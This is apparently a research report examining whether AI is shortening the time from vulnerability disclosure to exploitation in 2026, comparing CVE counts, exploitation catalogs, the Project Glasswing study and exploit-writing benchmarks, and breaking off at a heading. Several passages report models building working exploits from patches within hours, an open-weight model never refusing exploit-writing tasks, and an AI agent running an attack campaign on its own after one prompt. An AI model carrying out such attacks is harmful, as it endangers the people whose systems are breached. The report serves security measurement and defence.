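The number of flaws disclosed each month kept growing after the first half of 2026. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January, 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August. The totals in Mosk's dataset imply about 15,500 in October. In late September, experts were projecting 96,000 CVEs for the whole year, according to *Google*, an article in The Record (Greig, 2026). The actual count had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026).

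When disclosure grows this quickly, the number of exploited flaws, their share of all flaws and the time attackers take can each tell a different story. Suppose vendors normally disclose 1,000 flaws a month and attackers exploit 10 of them, each 20 days after disclosure. Then the number of disclosures doubles:

| | Disclosed | Exploited | Share exploited | Time to exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
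| Before the surge | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 20 days |
| Attackers ignore the extra flaws | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 20 days |
| Attackers also exploit four of the extra flaws | 2,000 | 14 | 0.7% | 20 days |
| Attackers exploit the same 14 flaws twice as fast | 2,000 | 14 | 0.7% | 10 days |

In the third row, the number of exploited flaws is up by 40%, but their share of all disclosed flaws is down by 30%. The fourth row has the same count and share as the third, so neither measure can show that attackers have become faster.

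### Where the extra disclosures come from

Microsoft's monthly security releases are an extreme case. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, an article for Cisco's threat intelligence unit Talos, reports 975 advisories for September and 1,415 for October, compared with about 100 a month before June. Attackers had exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws, according to Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. That is a tiny share, though it will probably grow as more evidence surfaces.

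Talos attributes the surge to AI models finding known types of flaw in decades-old code. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also points to other causes, including more security advisories on GitHub, organisations clearing backlogs of unpublished CVEs, and open-source projects getting sustained scrutiny for the first time.

Exploitation has grown much less than disclosure. Hinton reports that published CVEs rose 105% from a year earlier, while additions to CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities rose 37%. Talos argues that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and they use the same ones against many organisations. The catalog doesn't show this reuse because it counts each flaw once, regardless of the number of victims.

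Talos also expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. If so, the share of flaws that attackers exploit could rise again simply because there are fewer new disclosures.

### Google's count and VulnCheck's ratio

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and exploitation. Google counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. Greig reports that Google attributes the increase to the "rapid, targeted weaponization" of high-risk flaws rather than to a large number of zero-days.

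Garrity reached a less alarming conclusion from VulnCheck's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). Early exploitation held steady in the first half of 2026, and the ratio of exploited flaws to CVEs fell. This KEV-to-CVE ratio is the number of flaws added to the catalog divided by the number of CVEs published in the same period. It fell from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In the first half of 2026 alone, catalog additions rose by 10% and CVEs by 45%, which lowered the ratio by about a quarter.

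The ratio doesn't measure the chance that attackers will exploit a newly disclosed flaw, because almost a third of the 495 additions had been public for more than a year and so count among the exploited flaws but not the new CVEs. Attackers have also had little time to exploit many of the new CVEs. Garrity therefore thinks it is too early to say whether exploitation will catch up with disclosure.

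Monthly averages make the two datasets easier to compare:

| Flaws per month | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, all exploited flaws | 10.6 | 17.6 (January–August) | +67% |
| Google, zero-days | 8 | 11 (January–August) | +38% |
| Google, n-days | about 2.6 | about 6.6 (January–August) | about +150% |
| VulnCheck, all additions | 73.7 | 82.5 (January–June) | +12% |
| VulnCheck, additions less than a year old | 47.0 | 57.8 (January–June) | +23% |

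The n-day row is approximate because it is the remainder after subtracting Google's rounded averages for zero-days. It still supports Google's explanation, since n-days account for more than half of the increase. Zero-days rose less, and much of their rise came in August, when Google counted 22, compared with an average of between nine and ten in the other seven months.

The 2026 flaws had less time to be counted as exploited than the 2025 flaws, so right truncation can't explain the increase in Google's data. The increase would probably be larger if both groups had been tracked for the same length of time.

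### What could reconcile them

VulnCheck's figures stop in June, before the busiest months for disclosure and before Google's spike in zero-days. Talos's reports on CISA's catalog suggest that this cutoff matters. Additions to the catalog were roughly in line with 2025 in the first quarter (Cisco Talos, *The Q1 Vulnerability Pulse*), up 13% by the middle of the year (Cisco Talos, *Don't swing at everything*), and up 37% by October. If these are running totals for the year, and the 2025 additions came at an even rate, additions in the third quarter of 2026 must have been about 85% higher than in the same quarter of 2025.

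If Google's data followed the same pattern, it would show about 111 exploited flaws for January to August. The 2025 rate would have given 85, and Google counted 141. The later months can therefore explain a little under half of the increase from 85 to 141.

VulnCheck's catalog is several times larger than Google's count and includes many flaws in WordPress plugins. Google bases its annual zero-day counts on its own research and outside reports it considers reliable. If it compiled its September count in a similar way, that count probably leaves out many of the plugin flaws.

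The increases are much closer in absolute terms than in percentage terms. Google recorded about seven more exploited flaws a month than in 2025, and VulnCheck added about 11 more flaws a month that were less than a year old. Even if VulnCheck's catalog included all of Google's extra flaws, they would raise its total by no more than about a tenth.

Both sources also show n-days rising. Google's count rose by about four a month, while the number of flaws that reached VulnCheck's evidence threshold 1–31 days after publication rose by about six. The sources differ on the earliest attacks. Google's zero-day count rose, but VulnCheck had fewer flaws with evidence of exploitation by the day of publication. Some of this difference comes from their different starting dates and the late CVEs in VulnCheck's 2025 figure.

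Comparing exploited flaws with all CVEs may be misleading, because attackers have no use for most CVEs. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the number of flaws Google rates as high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. That is a 167% increase, compared with 113% for all disclosures, although high-risk flaws still make up only 3% of the total. Attackers may have exploited more flaws because they had more useful ones to choose from.

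These differences make the two results compatible. More new flaws were exploited in 2026, especially after disclosure, but the number disclosed grew much faster. The increase Google reported is still weak evidence that attackers are faster, because a larger supply of suitable flaws would also lead to more exploited n-days. Google says only that it is "possible" that attackers find it easier to analyse patches with AI than to discover zero-days.

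### What happened when defenders got a better model first

Project Glasswing offers a way to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of attackers. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave a small group of US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. The 12 launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Anthropic. IBM joined in May. The partners could use the model only for defensive work on their own and open-source software. Some had been using it for several weeks before the launch.

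Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared these 13 organisations with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could get access later. The method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other over the same months. If disclosures double in the first group and stay flat in the second, the doubling counts as the effect of access. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

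In the six months after the launch, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm. The potentially most damaging flaws increased about two and a half times.

A backlog of old reports seems unlikely to explain the increase. Vendors reserve a CVE number when they accept or confirm a flaw, and the median wait between reservation and publication fell from 75 days to 22. Mosk also tested a made-up launch date one year earlier and found no effect. A comparison with 26 large firms outside China gives a smaller increase of about 40%. That comparison ends in May because some of the firms may have gained access in June.

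Mosk measured exploitation over fixed windows of one, two and three months. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure fell by about 70%.

The number of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms did not change detectably relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The Glasswing firms continued to disclose about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk therefore calls the fall in the share "dilution". This is plausible because average disclosures per Glasswing firm rose from 29 to 116 a month. If the number of exploited flaws stayed constant, that rise alone would cut a share of 1.4% to about 0.35%.

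More scanning by vendors can lower the zero-day share even if the number of zero-days stays the same. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because someone has noticed an attack, whereas they find other flaws by scanning their code, and more scanning adds flaws that attackers were not using. The fall in the share therefore does not by itself show that defenders found flaws before attackers could use them, which Mosk calls pre-emption. Pre-emption would reduce the number of zero-days, and Mosk found no such reduction.

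It may be too soon to see a fall in exploited zero-days. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The Glasswing firms also have only about four exploited zero-days a month, so even a large fall could easily fail to show up in six months of data.

The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code did rise roughly in line with disclosures, by about two thirds compared with the large non-Chinese firms. Someone who used exploit code as a proxy for attacks would have concluded that exploitation had grown just as much. A widely used system that predicts exploitation also rated the extra flaws as no less dangerous than earlier ones. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws, which fits Talos's explanation.

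### How much weight the Glasswing results can bear

Mosk describes the fall in the exploited share as "suggestive rather than established". With only 13 treated firms, the usual statistical methods may overstate the result's precision. The one-month fall is clear only in the comparison with Chinese firms, and the three-month fall only in the comparison with the other large firms.

The comparison with Chinese firms also rests on little data. In the study's one-year window, attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese firms' products within three months of publication, compared with 59 in Glasswing firms' products. Chinese firms are smaller on average and follow stricter disclosure rules, and people take longer to notice attacks on their products. The comparison accounts for these differences only if they stayed constant.

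Mosk's data show no change in the number of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms, which rules out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall. The firms do some of the detection themselves, but CISA's catalog alone gave the same pattern, which makes it less likely that one vendor's reporting produced the result.

Access to the model also affected firms outside the programme. After the launch, independent researchers who had worked only on Glasswing code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. So AI at a few large companies can raise disclosures at companies that don't have it, and comparing the two groups may understate the total effect.

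The study's most important limit on the question of speed is that Mosk could not estimate the time from disclosure to exploitation. Only five Glasswing flaws from the launch period had a first known attack within 90 days after disclosure. The study is good evidence that AI changed what defenders disclosed, but it can't show whether attackers responded faster to each disclosure.

### Flaws discovered by AI

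Another approach is to track the flaws that AI discovered. Garrity combined a list of disclosures attributed to Anthropic with one from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws on the combined list, or 1.3%. VulnCheck's own decoys recorded attacks on four.

Garrity compares the 14 exploited flaws among 1,061 AI-discovered ones with the 1.4% KEV-to-CVE ratio and finds no sign that such flaws are more likely to be exploited. But that ratio includes old flaws, so it is a poor comparison for recent discoveries. In Mosk's data, attackers exploited about 1% of all CVEs within three months of publication. At that rate, about 11 of the 1,061 would have been exploited. Fourteen is too close to 11 to show a difference, particularly since the listed flaws have been public for different lengths of time.

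There are reasons to expect that AI-discovered flaws will eventually be exploited at a different rate from others. Mascellino reports that Google found 50% of the flaws it considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of others. Google rated 58% of the likely AI discoveries medium-risk, against 28% of the rest. It thinks this is largely because researchers often point their AI agents at critical infrastructure. It calls the confirmed exploitation of AI-discovered flaws, such as one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, an early indicator and not yet a trend.

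The lists cover only flaws that someone reported and credited to AI. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it or credit the AI, so the 1.3% applies mainly to flaws that defenders and researchers find.

Counts based on credits also leave out much of the defenders' work. Garrity found that Anthropic's 23,019 reported findings had led to only 126 published CVEs, one of them exploited, and argues that AI discovery has been overhyped. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the Glasswing firms. Both numbers can be right, because a company that finds a flaw with Anthropic's model can publish it without crediting Anthropic.

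### How defenders' AI can hide or mimic faster attacks

Pre-emption would change the recorded time to exploit as well as the number of zero-days. Suppose attackers would normally exploit 100 flaws, 40 of them 30 days before disclosure and 60 of them 20 days after it. The mean time to exploit is zero days. If defenders use AI to find and patch 20 of the 40 zero-days before anyone attacks, and attackers abandon those flaws, the mean rises to 7.5 days and attackers appear to have slowed down.

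If AI also let attackers exploit the 60 n-days in 10 days instead of 20, the mean would return to zero. Anyone who followed only the mean would see no change, even though attackers had become twice as fast at exploiting disclosed flaws.

Defenders can also make attackers look faster. Suppose attackers had already built exploits for the 20 flaws that defenders patched and, instead of abandoning those exploits, used them two days after the patch on systems that were still unpatched. There are now 80 n-days, and their mean time to exploit is 15.5 days instead of 20. The mean fell by almost a quarter because attackers used 20 existing exploits after disclosure instead of before it, not because they analysed any patch more quickly.

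Even separate figures for zero-days and n-days can therefore mislead when defenders have new tools. Knowing how each flaw was found would help, since a flaw that a vendor found by scanning is different from one it learned about from an attack. The official CVE list names a finder for fewer than half of CVEs. Mosk could identify at least one finder for 73%, but only by combining that list with vendors' advisories, reward programmes and records of code changes.

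Defenders will likely affect these figures more over time. Anthropic reported in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month and had not yet disclosed most of them. As vendors publish these flaws, the exploited share will tend to fall, and attackers will have more patches to study.

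## How fast AI writes exploits and how fast attackers use them

Vendors that find more flaws with AI also publish more patches, and AI models can now turn some of those patches into exploits within hours. Attackers don't necessarily strike within hours as a result. It helps to keep three times apart:

- Build time is how long a model takes to write a working exploit for a known flaw in a test.
- Publication time is how long after disclosure someone first makes exploit code public (X − D).
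- Attack time is how long after disclosure attackers first use the flaw (E − D).

Build time fell steeply in 2026. Publication time may have fallen too, though the best-known figure greatly overstates the drop. The evidence that attack time has fallen is much weaker.

### Build time in tests

The most detailed timings come from Anthropic. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several models 18 security patches for the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser, without the advisories. For 14 of the flaws, Claude Mythos Preview caused a crash that happened only in the unpatched version, the first in about 12 minutes. For eight of those, it then built an exploit that could run an attacker's code. The first took just under an hour, and all eight were ready in roughly 12 hours. The first exploit would have been ready 18 days before the corrected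 Firefox came out if work had begun when Mozilla added the fix to its public source code.

Writing exploits for Windows is harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Mythos Preview was given 21 Windows patches from early 2026 and crashed the system through 18 of the flaws, at a total cost of about $2,200. It also built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, built two Firefox exploits and none for Windows.

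These times make the AI look somewhat more capable than it is. Each is the fastest of three attempts at a flaw, and the attempts apparently ran in parallel. The Firefox exploits ran against only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser, and the Windows exploits are useful only to an attacker who already has an account on the machine.

Xiao and colleagues contrast these hours with Mandiant's older data, in which they say attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 n-days. The percentages that Metrick and colleagues published suggest instead that attackers exploited about 16 of the 25 within a month. Xiao and colleagues also compare the time to build an exploit with the time until an attack, which includes everything else an attacker has to do.

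Triggering a flaw remains much cheaper than exploiting it. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), the better of two model settings triggered 56 Linux kernel flaws, taking an average of 12 minutes and costing $2.49 for each.

### What the ExploitBench scores count

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests AI models on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Each model gets the source code, the patch and up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. The benchmark checks 16 separate steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants.

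The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own version of the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed 57.2% of the steps across all the flaws, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 therefore completed about 70% as many steps as Mythos Preview, but Lee and Brumley found a much larger gap in complete exploits. Mythos Preview built them for 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 built one for a single flaw, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own software.

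A model can get a respectable score without completing any exploits. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% but completed none, while the most capable models completed an average of 20 of 41.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on a test of older flaws. OpenAI was concerned that these flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed V8 flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39.0% on these newer flaws, which date from June to August 2026. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits.

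Earlier exposure may explain part of the drop from 100% to 39%. But the new test also includes official releases of Chrome, and some of the vulnerabilities it covers may not allow a complete exploit. The 39% figure is more useful for judging timing, because an attacker who starts from a new patch has no published analysis to draw on.

ExploitGym covers a wider range of software, with 898 known flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws (17%) within two hours each, with some common defences switched off. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra exploited 42.4% without a time limit.

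Real systems are still harder for AI to exploit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware, some of which require the model to find a new flaw. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and none in the top category.

A model may also start building an exploit before the flaw is disclosed. Anil Madhavapeddy's agent built its exploit from a rough hint, without a patch, and Schneier quotes him as saying that he could have been exploiting the flaw "well before the public patch was available". Schneier also quotes the programmer Simon Willison on embargoes, the periods in which open-source developers discuss a flaw privately before releasing a fix. Willison argues that if a hint is enough to build an exploit, a leak during the embargo could lead to a zero-day attack. But Madhavapeddy's example covers only one flaw, in software he knew well, and he had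 a genuine report to work from.

### Why attacks may not speed up as much

Writing the exploit is only part of an attack. Suppose an attacker is busy with other work for the first 12 days after a flaw is disclosed, then spends 6 days writing the exploit and 2 days finding targets and preparing servers. The attack comes 20 days after disclosure. If AI cuts the writing from 6 days to one hour, that step is 144 times faster, but the attack still comes about 14 days after disclosure. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection also take time and resources.

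Making an exploit reliable can add more delay. An attacker may get only one attempt before the target's defenders notice, so an exploit that works every time is far more useful than one that works occasionally. Cheng and colleagues describe one V8 flaw for which Mythos Preview built an almost perfectly reliable exploit, although the publicly known ones worked only by chance. But a laboratory copy of a program doesn't have the unusual settings and security products of real networks, where the PaperCut attacker's exploit often failed.

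The best test results also come from models that most attackers could not use in the same form. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, and the testers of public models switched off safeguards that ordinary users face. Attackers can run open-weight models without such restrictions, but these models are less capable. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 never refused to continue on the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards.

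Many attackers also have little reason to hurry. More than half of the flaws VulnCheck listed as exploited in 2025 had CVE numbers from earlier years. A criminal who can still break into enough networks with a two-year-old exploit gains little by attacking a new flaw on the day it is disclosed. An intelligence service targeting one organisation has to wait for a flaw in a product that organisation uses.

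Even if AI speeds up most attackers, the recorded time to exploit may stay the same, because it depends only on the first attacker. Suppose one expert group exploits a flaw two days after disclosure, and ten less skilled groups need a month. If AI lets those ten exploit it on day three, defenders face eleven groups in the first three days instead of one, but the recorded time to exploit is still two days.

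AI could even lengthen the recorded times by making exploits easier to write. If attackers use it to go back to flaws they had ignored for years, the catalogs will record an interval of several years for each one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one in the "unlikely" group.

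The test results are therefore compatible with VulnCheck's flat count of flaws exploited within 31 days in the first half of 2026. That period also ended before models as capable as Mythos Preview were widely available. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected them to be within 6 to 12 months, so data from late 2026 and 2027 will be a much better test of whether attacks follow from wider access.

### Cogent's fall from 125 days to half a day

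Cogent, which sells AI agents for fixing vulnerabilities, reported the sharpest drop in exploit publication time. According to its *Exploits Outpace Scanner Detection for 62% of Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), AI-assisted development cut the average time from disclosure to a working exploit from 125.3 days in January 2025 to 0.5 days in April 2026.

Cogent measured the time from a CVE's publication to the earliest exploit date in Exploit-DB or the catalogs of exploited flaws kept by CISA and VulnCheck. It did not measure how long anyone spent developing an exploit. Only Exploit-DB contains exploit code, so the average appears to mix X − D with L − D. Cogent's description of its method does not indicate that anyone tested whether the exploits worked.

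Truncation is a bigger problem. *62% of Critical Vulnerabilities Have Exploits Circulating Before Scanners Can Detect Them*, by Cogent's co-founder Sng, gives averages for several months, apparently grouped by when the CVEs were published. The last column below shows the longest interval that a flaw from each month could have had by 27 May 2026, when Cogent announced its results.

| CVE published in | Average time to exploit | Longest possible interval |
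| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 125.3 days | 511 days |
| March 2025 | 51.5 days | 452 days |
| April 2025 | 70.1 days | 421 days |
| January 2026 | 26.3 days | 146 days |
| April 2026 | 0.5 days | 56 days |

The average time to exploit for flaws published in April 2026 could not have been 125 days, however slowly people wrote exploits, because too little time had passed since publication. For example, if ten flaws published each month eventually got exploits, seven might get them after half a day and the others after 300, 400 and 450 days. The average would then fall from about 115 days for January 2025 to half a day for April 2026 even if people wrote exploits no faster, because the three slower exploits for April's flaws would not have appeared yet.

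Truncation can't explain why the average more than halved between January and March 2025, since both groups had well over a year of follow-up. But the average rose again in April, which suggests that a few flaws were moving it. Sng attributes the swings to a few prominent flaws with rapid exploits. Slow exploits are a more likely cause, because one interval of 400 days can shift a monthly mean far more than one interval of zero.

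Sng considers the decline from January to April 2026 the more important signal, but those months have the shortest follow-up and are therefore the weakest evidence in the series. Cogent could resolve much of this uncertainty by calculating, for every month, the share of CVEs that had an exploit within three weeks of publication.

The mean is also a poor guide to how long defenders used to have. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* covers 1,665 CVEs, with data from October 2025. A proof of concept took 43 days to appear on average, but 56% of the flaws had one in less than a week. Sng's statement that security teams had "roughly four months" at the start of 2025 was probably untrue for most flaws that had an exploit written for them.

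Sng explains how a language model can turn a patch into exploit code but gives no count of exploits written this way. Security Boulevard (2026) advised caution about the figures, saying that vendors use such research to support their own products.

### Exploit code that does not work

AI can shorten the time from disclosure to published exploit code even when that code does not work. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 CVEs from 2025, and its coverage of same-year CVEs rose 16.5% from the year before. In *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*, Condon attributes part of the rise to AI-generated proofs of concept and says much of that code does not work or is fake.

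If someone posts fake exploit code an hour after disclosure and a working exploit follows six days later, a database that accepts both will record a delay of one hour. This problem especially affects Akhoundali and colleagues' GitHub medians, because they include repositories without working code.

Better models will presumably write fewer broken exploits, which would make these databases more accurate. But the recorded time from disclosure to exploit publication might not change, because fake exploits have already brought it close to zero.

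### Microsoft's "under 24 hours"

*AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) reports on Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report. It describes the under-24-hour figure in one place as the median time from a vulnerability's discovery to its "weaponization", and in another as the median time from discovery to active exploitation.

The time taken to build an exploit is different from the time until attackers use it. Weaponisation normally means turning a flaw into a usable exploit, which may then go unused. If Microsoft counted weaponisation in this sense, its figure is closer to build time than to attack time. Measuring active exploitation instead would have required dates for real attacks.

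Both versions start at discovery, which can come weeks or years before disclosure. If a company finds a flaw in March and discloses it in May, and an attacker uses it the next day, the interval is two months from discovery but one day from disclosure. Unless Microsoft used "discovery" to mean disclosure, its figure can't extend Mandiant's series or VulnCheck's. Blake's article also mentions a 32-step attack on an emulated company network, but that test doesn't show how fast criminals act.

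### Public exploits as an early warning

The time to the first working public exploit would be easier to track than attack dates, because exploit code is visible the day someone posts it, whereas evidence of an attack can take months to surface. A monthly series would also be much less erratic, because there are far more exploits than recorded attacks. VulnCheck's catalog gained only about 420 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers that year, while more than 10,000 had some kind of exploit.

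By those numbers, treating every public exploit as a sign of attack would produce mostly false alarms. Even if all 420 exploited flaws had public exploits, they would make up only about 4% of flaws with public exploits. Mosk's results for the Glasswing companies also suggest that a rise in public exploits may not lead to more attacks.

Public exploit code is a useful warning only against attackers who wait for it, not those who have private exploits. Condon reports that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws linked to ransomware were discovered because criminals were already exploiting them, and that a third of all the ransomware flaws still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

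AI companies' rules about who can use their models to write exploits would also affect the measure. At its launch, GPT-6 Astra refused ordinary users' requests for proof-of-concept exploits, and OpenAI planned to relax this restriction for defenders. If thousands of researchers gain access to such a model, they may publish exploits sooner while attackers move no faster than before. The measure would therefore be good evidence that exploits had become easier to write, but much less reliable evidence that attackers had become faster.

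### What testing each exploit would take

Someone would have to run the code, starting with the earliest post for each flaw and continuing until one worked. The check would need to be at least as strict as the one in Anthropic's Firefox test, where the grader ran each exploit on a vulnerable copy of the program and a patched one, and counted it only if it worked on the vulnerable copy and failed on the patched one. Without such a check, an exploit can pass by using the wrong flaw. Mythos Preview broke into 226 targets on ExploitGym, but in 69 of them it did not use the intended flaw.

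Testers would also need a fixed definition of "working", since causing a crash is much easier than taking control of the machine. They would need to repeat each run, because some exploits succeed only part of the time. They would also have to run the code exactly as published. If an AI agent repaired a broken exploit during testing and nobody noticed, a fake would be counted as a success and the recorded date would be too early.

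Setting up the vulnerable software would be a bigger obstacle than computing costs. *FORGE* (2026) cites an earlier system, CVE-GENIE, that reproduced 51% of 841 CVEs at $2.77 per CVE. At that price, 10,000 CVEs would cost about $28,000. But CVE-GENIE failed at setup for 110 of the 841 CVEs and ran out of time or money on another 198. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) found that agents handled simple code libraries well but consistently failed when a target needed several connected components and a login. Newer models would probably handle more of these targets.

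The exploits that are hardest to test may be among the most important, because attackers favour VPN devices and other network equipment, which testers may have to buy or license. If testers skipped these products, the series would mostly cover open-source software that is easy to install. Adding them gradually as testing tools improved could by itself change the average. Testers could instead take a random sample of a few hundred new flaws each quarter, keep the mix of products the same, and mark every untested exploit as unknown. This would take longer, but the results would be much easier to interpret.

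## Whether AI caused the shorter window

Better AI is only one of many possible reasons that attackers are exploiting new flaws sooner. Attackers' use of AI is no longer in doubt, but saying that AI caused the change is a stronger claim, because it means that attackers would have taken longer without AI.

### The case for AI

Google's analysts come closest to claiming that AI caused the shorter window. They suggest that attackers may find it easier to analyse patches with AI than to look for new zero-days. If so, AI would mainly increase attacks on disclosed flaws, which fits the faster growth of n-days in Google's counts.

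Greig presents it as a finding that hackers are getting better at using AI on patches, but the sentence quoted from Google begins "It is possible". The larger supply of high-risk flaws could explain the same counts.

Documented attacks are better evidence that AI can speed up exploitation. The PaperCut attacker's agents went from an advisory to a working attack in an afternoon. CJ Moses of Amazon reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026 the company's decoys captured requests from AI agents that contained the working memory of real attack campaigns. The attackers were running ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing security with AI agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse flaws and check exploits.

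There are probably many more attacks that use AI than anyone has documented. Investigators often learn about AI use because an attacker was careless, for example by leaving a directory open to the internet or letting AI agents send their memory to a decoy. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, makes the same point about zero-days. A careful attacker's exploit might look like any other, so a short list of proven cases is weak evidence that attackers rarely use AI.

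### Explanations that do not need AI

The main problem with attributing the shorter window to AI is that much of the decline came too early. Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023. The models available in 2023 were far worse at exploit development than those that built Firefox exploits in 2026. The proportion is rough because Mandiant changed its selection rules during this period. Even so, AI can hardly explain most of the decline, though it could still explain a change in 2026.

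Criminals have also divided up the work, with some groups breaking in and passing the access to others, who steal data or install ransomware. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, such hand-offs occurred in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. The median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds.

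That is a fall of more than 99.9%, and it didn't require AI. The first group used to sell its access on forums, but now it often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. This hand-off comes after exploitation, so it isn't part of time to exploit. But specialisation could shorten time to exploit too, because a group that only breaks into systems can keep its scanners and target lists ready for the next flaw.

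Sharing exploits has a similar effect. When one group's exploit is leaked or shared, others can attack without analysing the patch. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups used a Microsoft SharePoint flaw as a zero-day in 2025 and three more used it after the July patches. Shared code would explain this sequence, but so would several groups analysing the patch at once. Sharing usually speeds up later attackers, but a leak before the patch can also make the first attack happen sooner.

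Attackers' interest in edge devices can lower the mean time to exploitation, even if only a few attacks come very early. Google found that 14% of the flaws exploited between January and August 2026 were in edge and security products. If attackers exploited 14% of a sample 50 days before the patch and the rest on the day of the patch, the mean would be −7 days, the same as Mandiant's estimate for 2025. Edge devices don't explain all the early attacks, though, because the three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025 were zero-days in business application servers.

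Each of these causes can also combine with AI. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), from the University of Texas at Austin's security centre RSOC, describes the recovered log of an AI agent that ran an attack after a single human prompt. When its attempts on an AI development tool stalled, the agent searched GitHub for popular exploit code from 2026. Such an attack depends on both the agent and the people who published the code, so it can't be cleanly attributed to either.

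### What investigators concluded, and for which months

The published judgements seem to disagree partly because they cover different months.

| Source | Months covered | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kutscher, for Mandiant | January–December 2025 | Breaches were not the direct result of AI |
| Garrity, for VulnCheck | January–June 2026 | The impact was "real but modest" |
| Google | January–August 2026 | AI is measurably changing discovery and exploitation |

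Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins in 2025 to basic human and organisational failures. Attackers did use AI that year, but most of the examples are of its use after a break-in. QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords, looks for AI tools on the victim's machine and prompts them to find configuration files. This can make a break-in more damaging, but it doesn't make it start any earlier.

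Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in the last three months of 2025, AI made attackers more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. Those gains can shorten an attack without making anyone faster at turning a patch into an exploit.

Garrity makes the "modest" judgement while discussing AI-assisted discovery and the capabilities of leading models. Garrity bases it mainly on how many AI-discovered flaws attackers have exploited and on the flat count of early exploitation. Neither measures how often attackers used AI to write exploits for flaws that people had found. The flat count is still evidence against a large effect on the speed of exploitation in those six months.

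VulnCheck's period ended two months before the PaperCut campaign, so Garrity and Google could both be right if AI began to matter during the summer. Neither Kutscher's judgement nor Garrity's should be assumed to still hold at the end of 2026.

### Why the trend alone proves little

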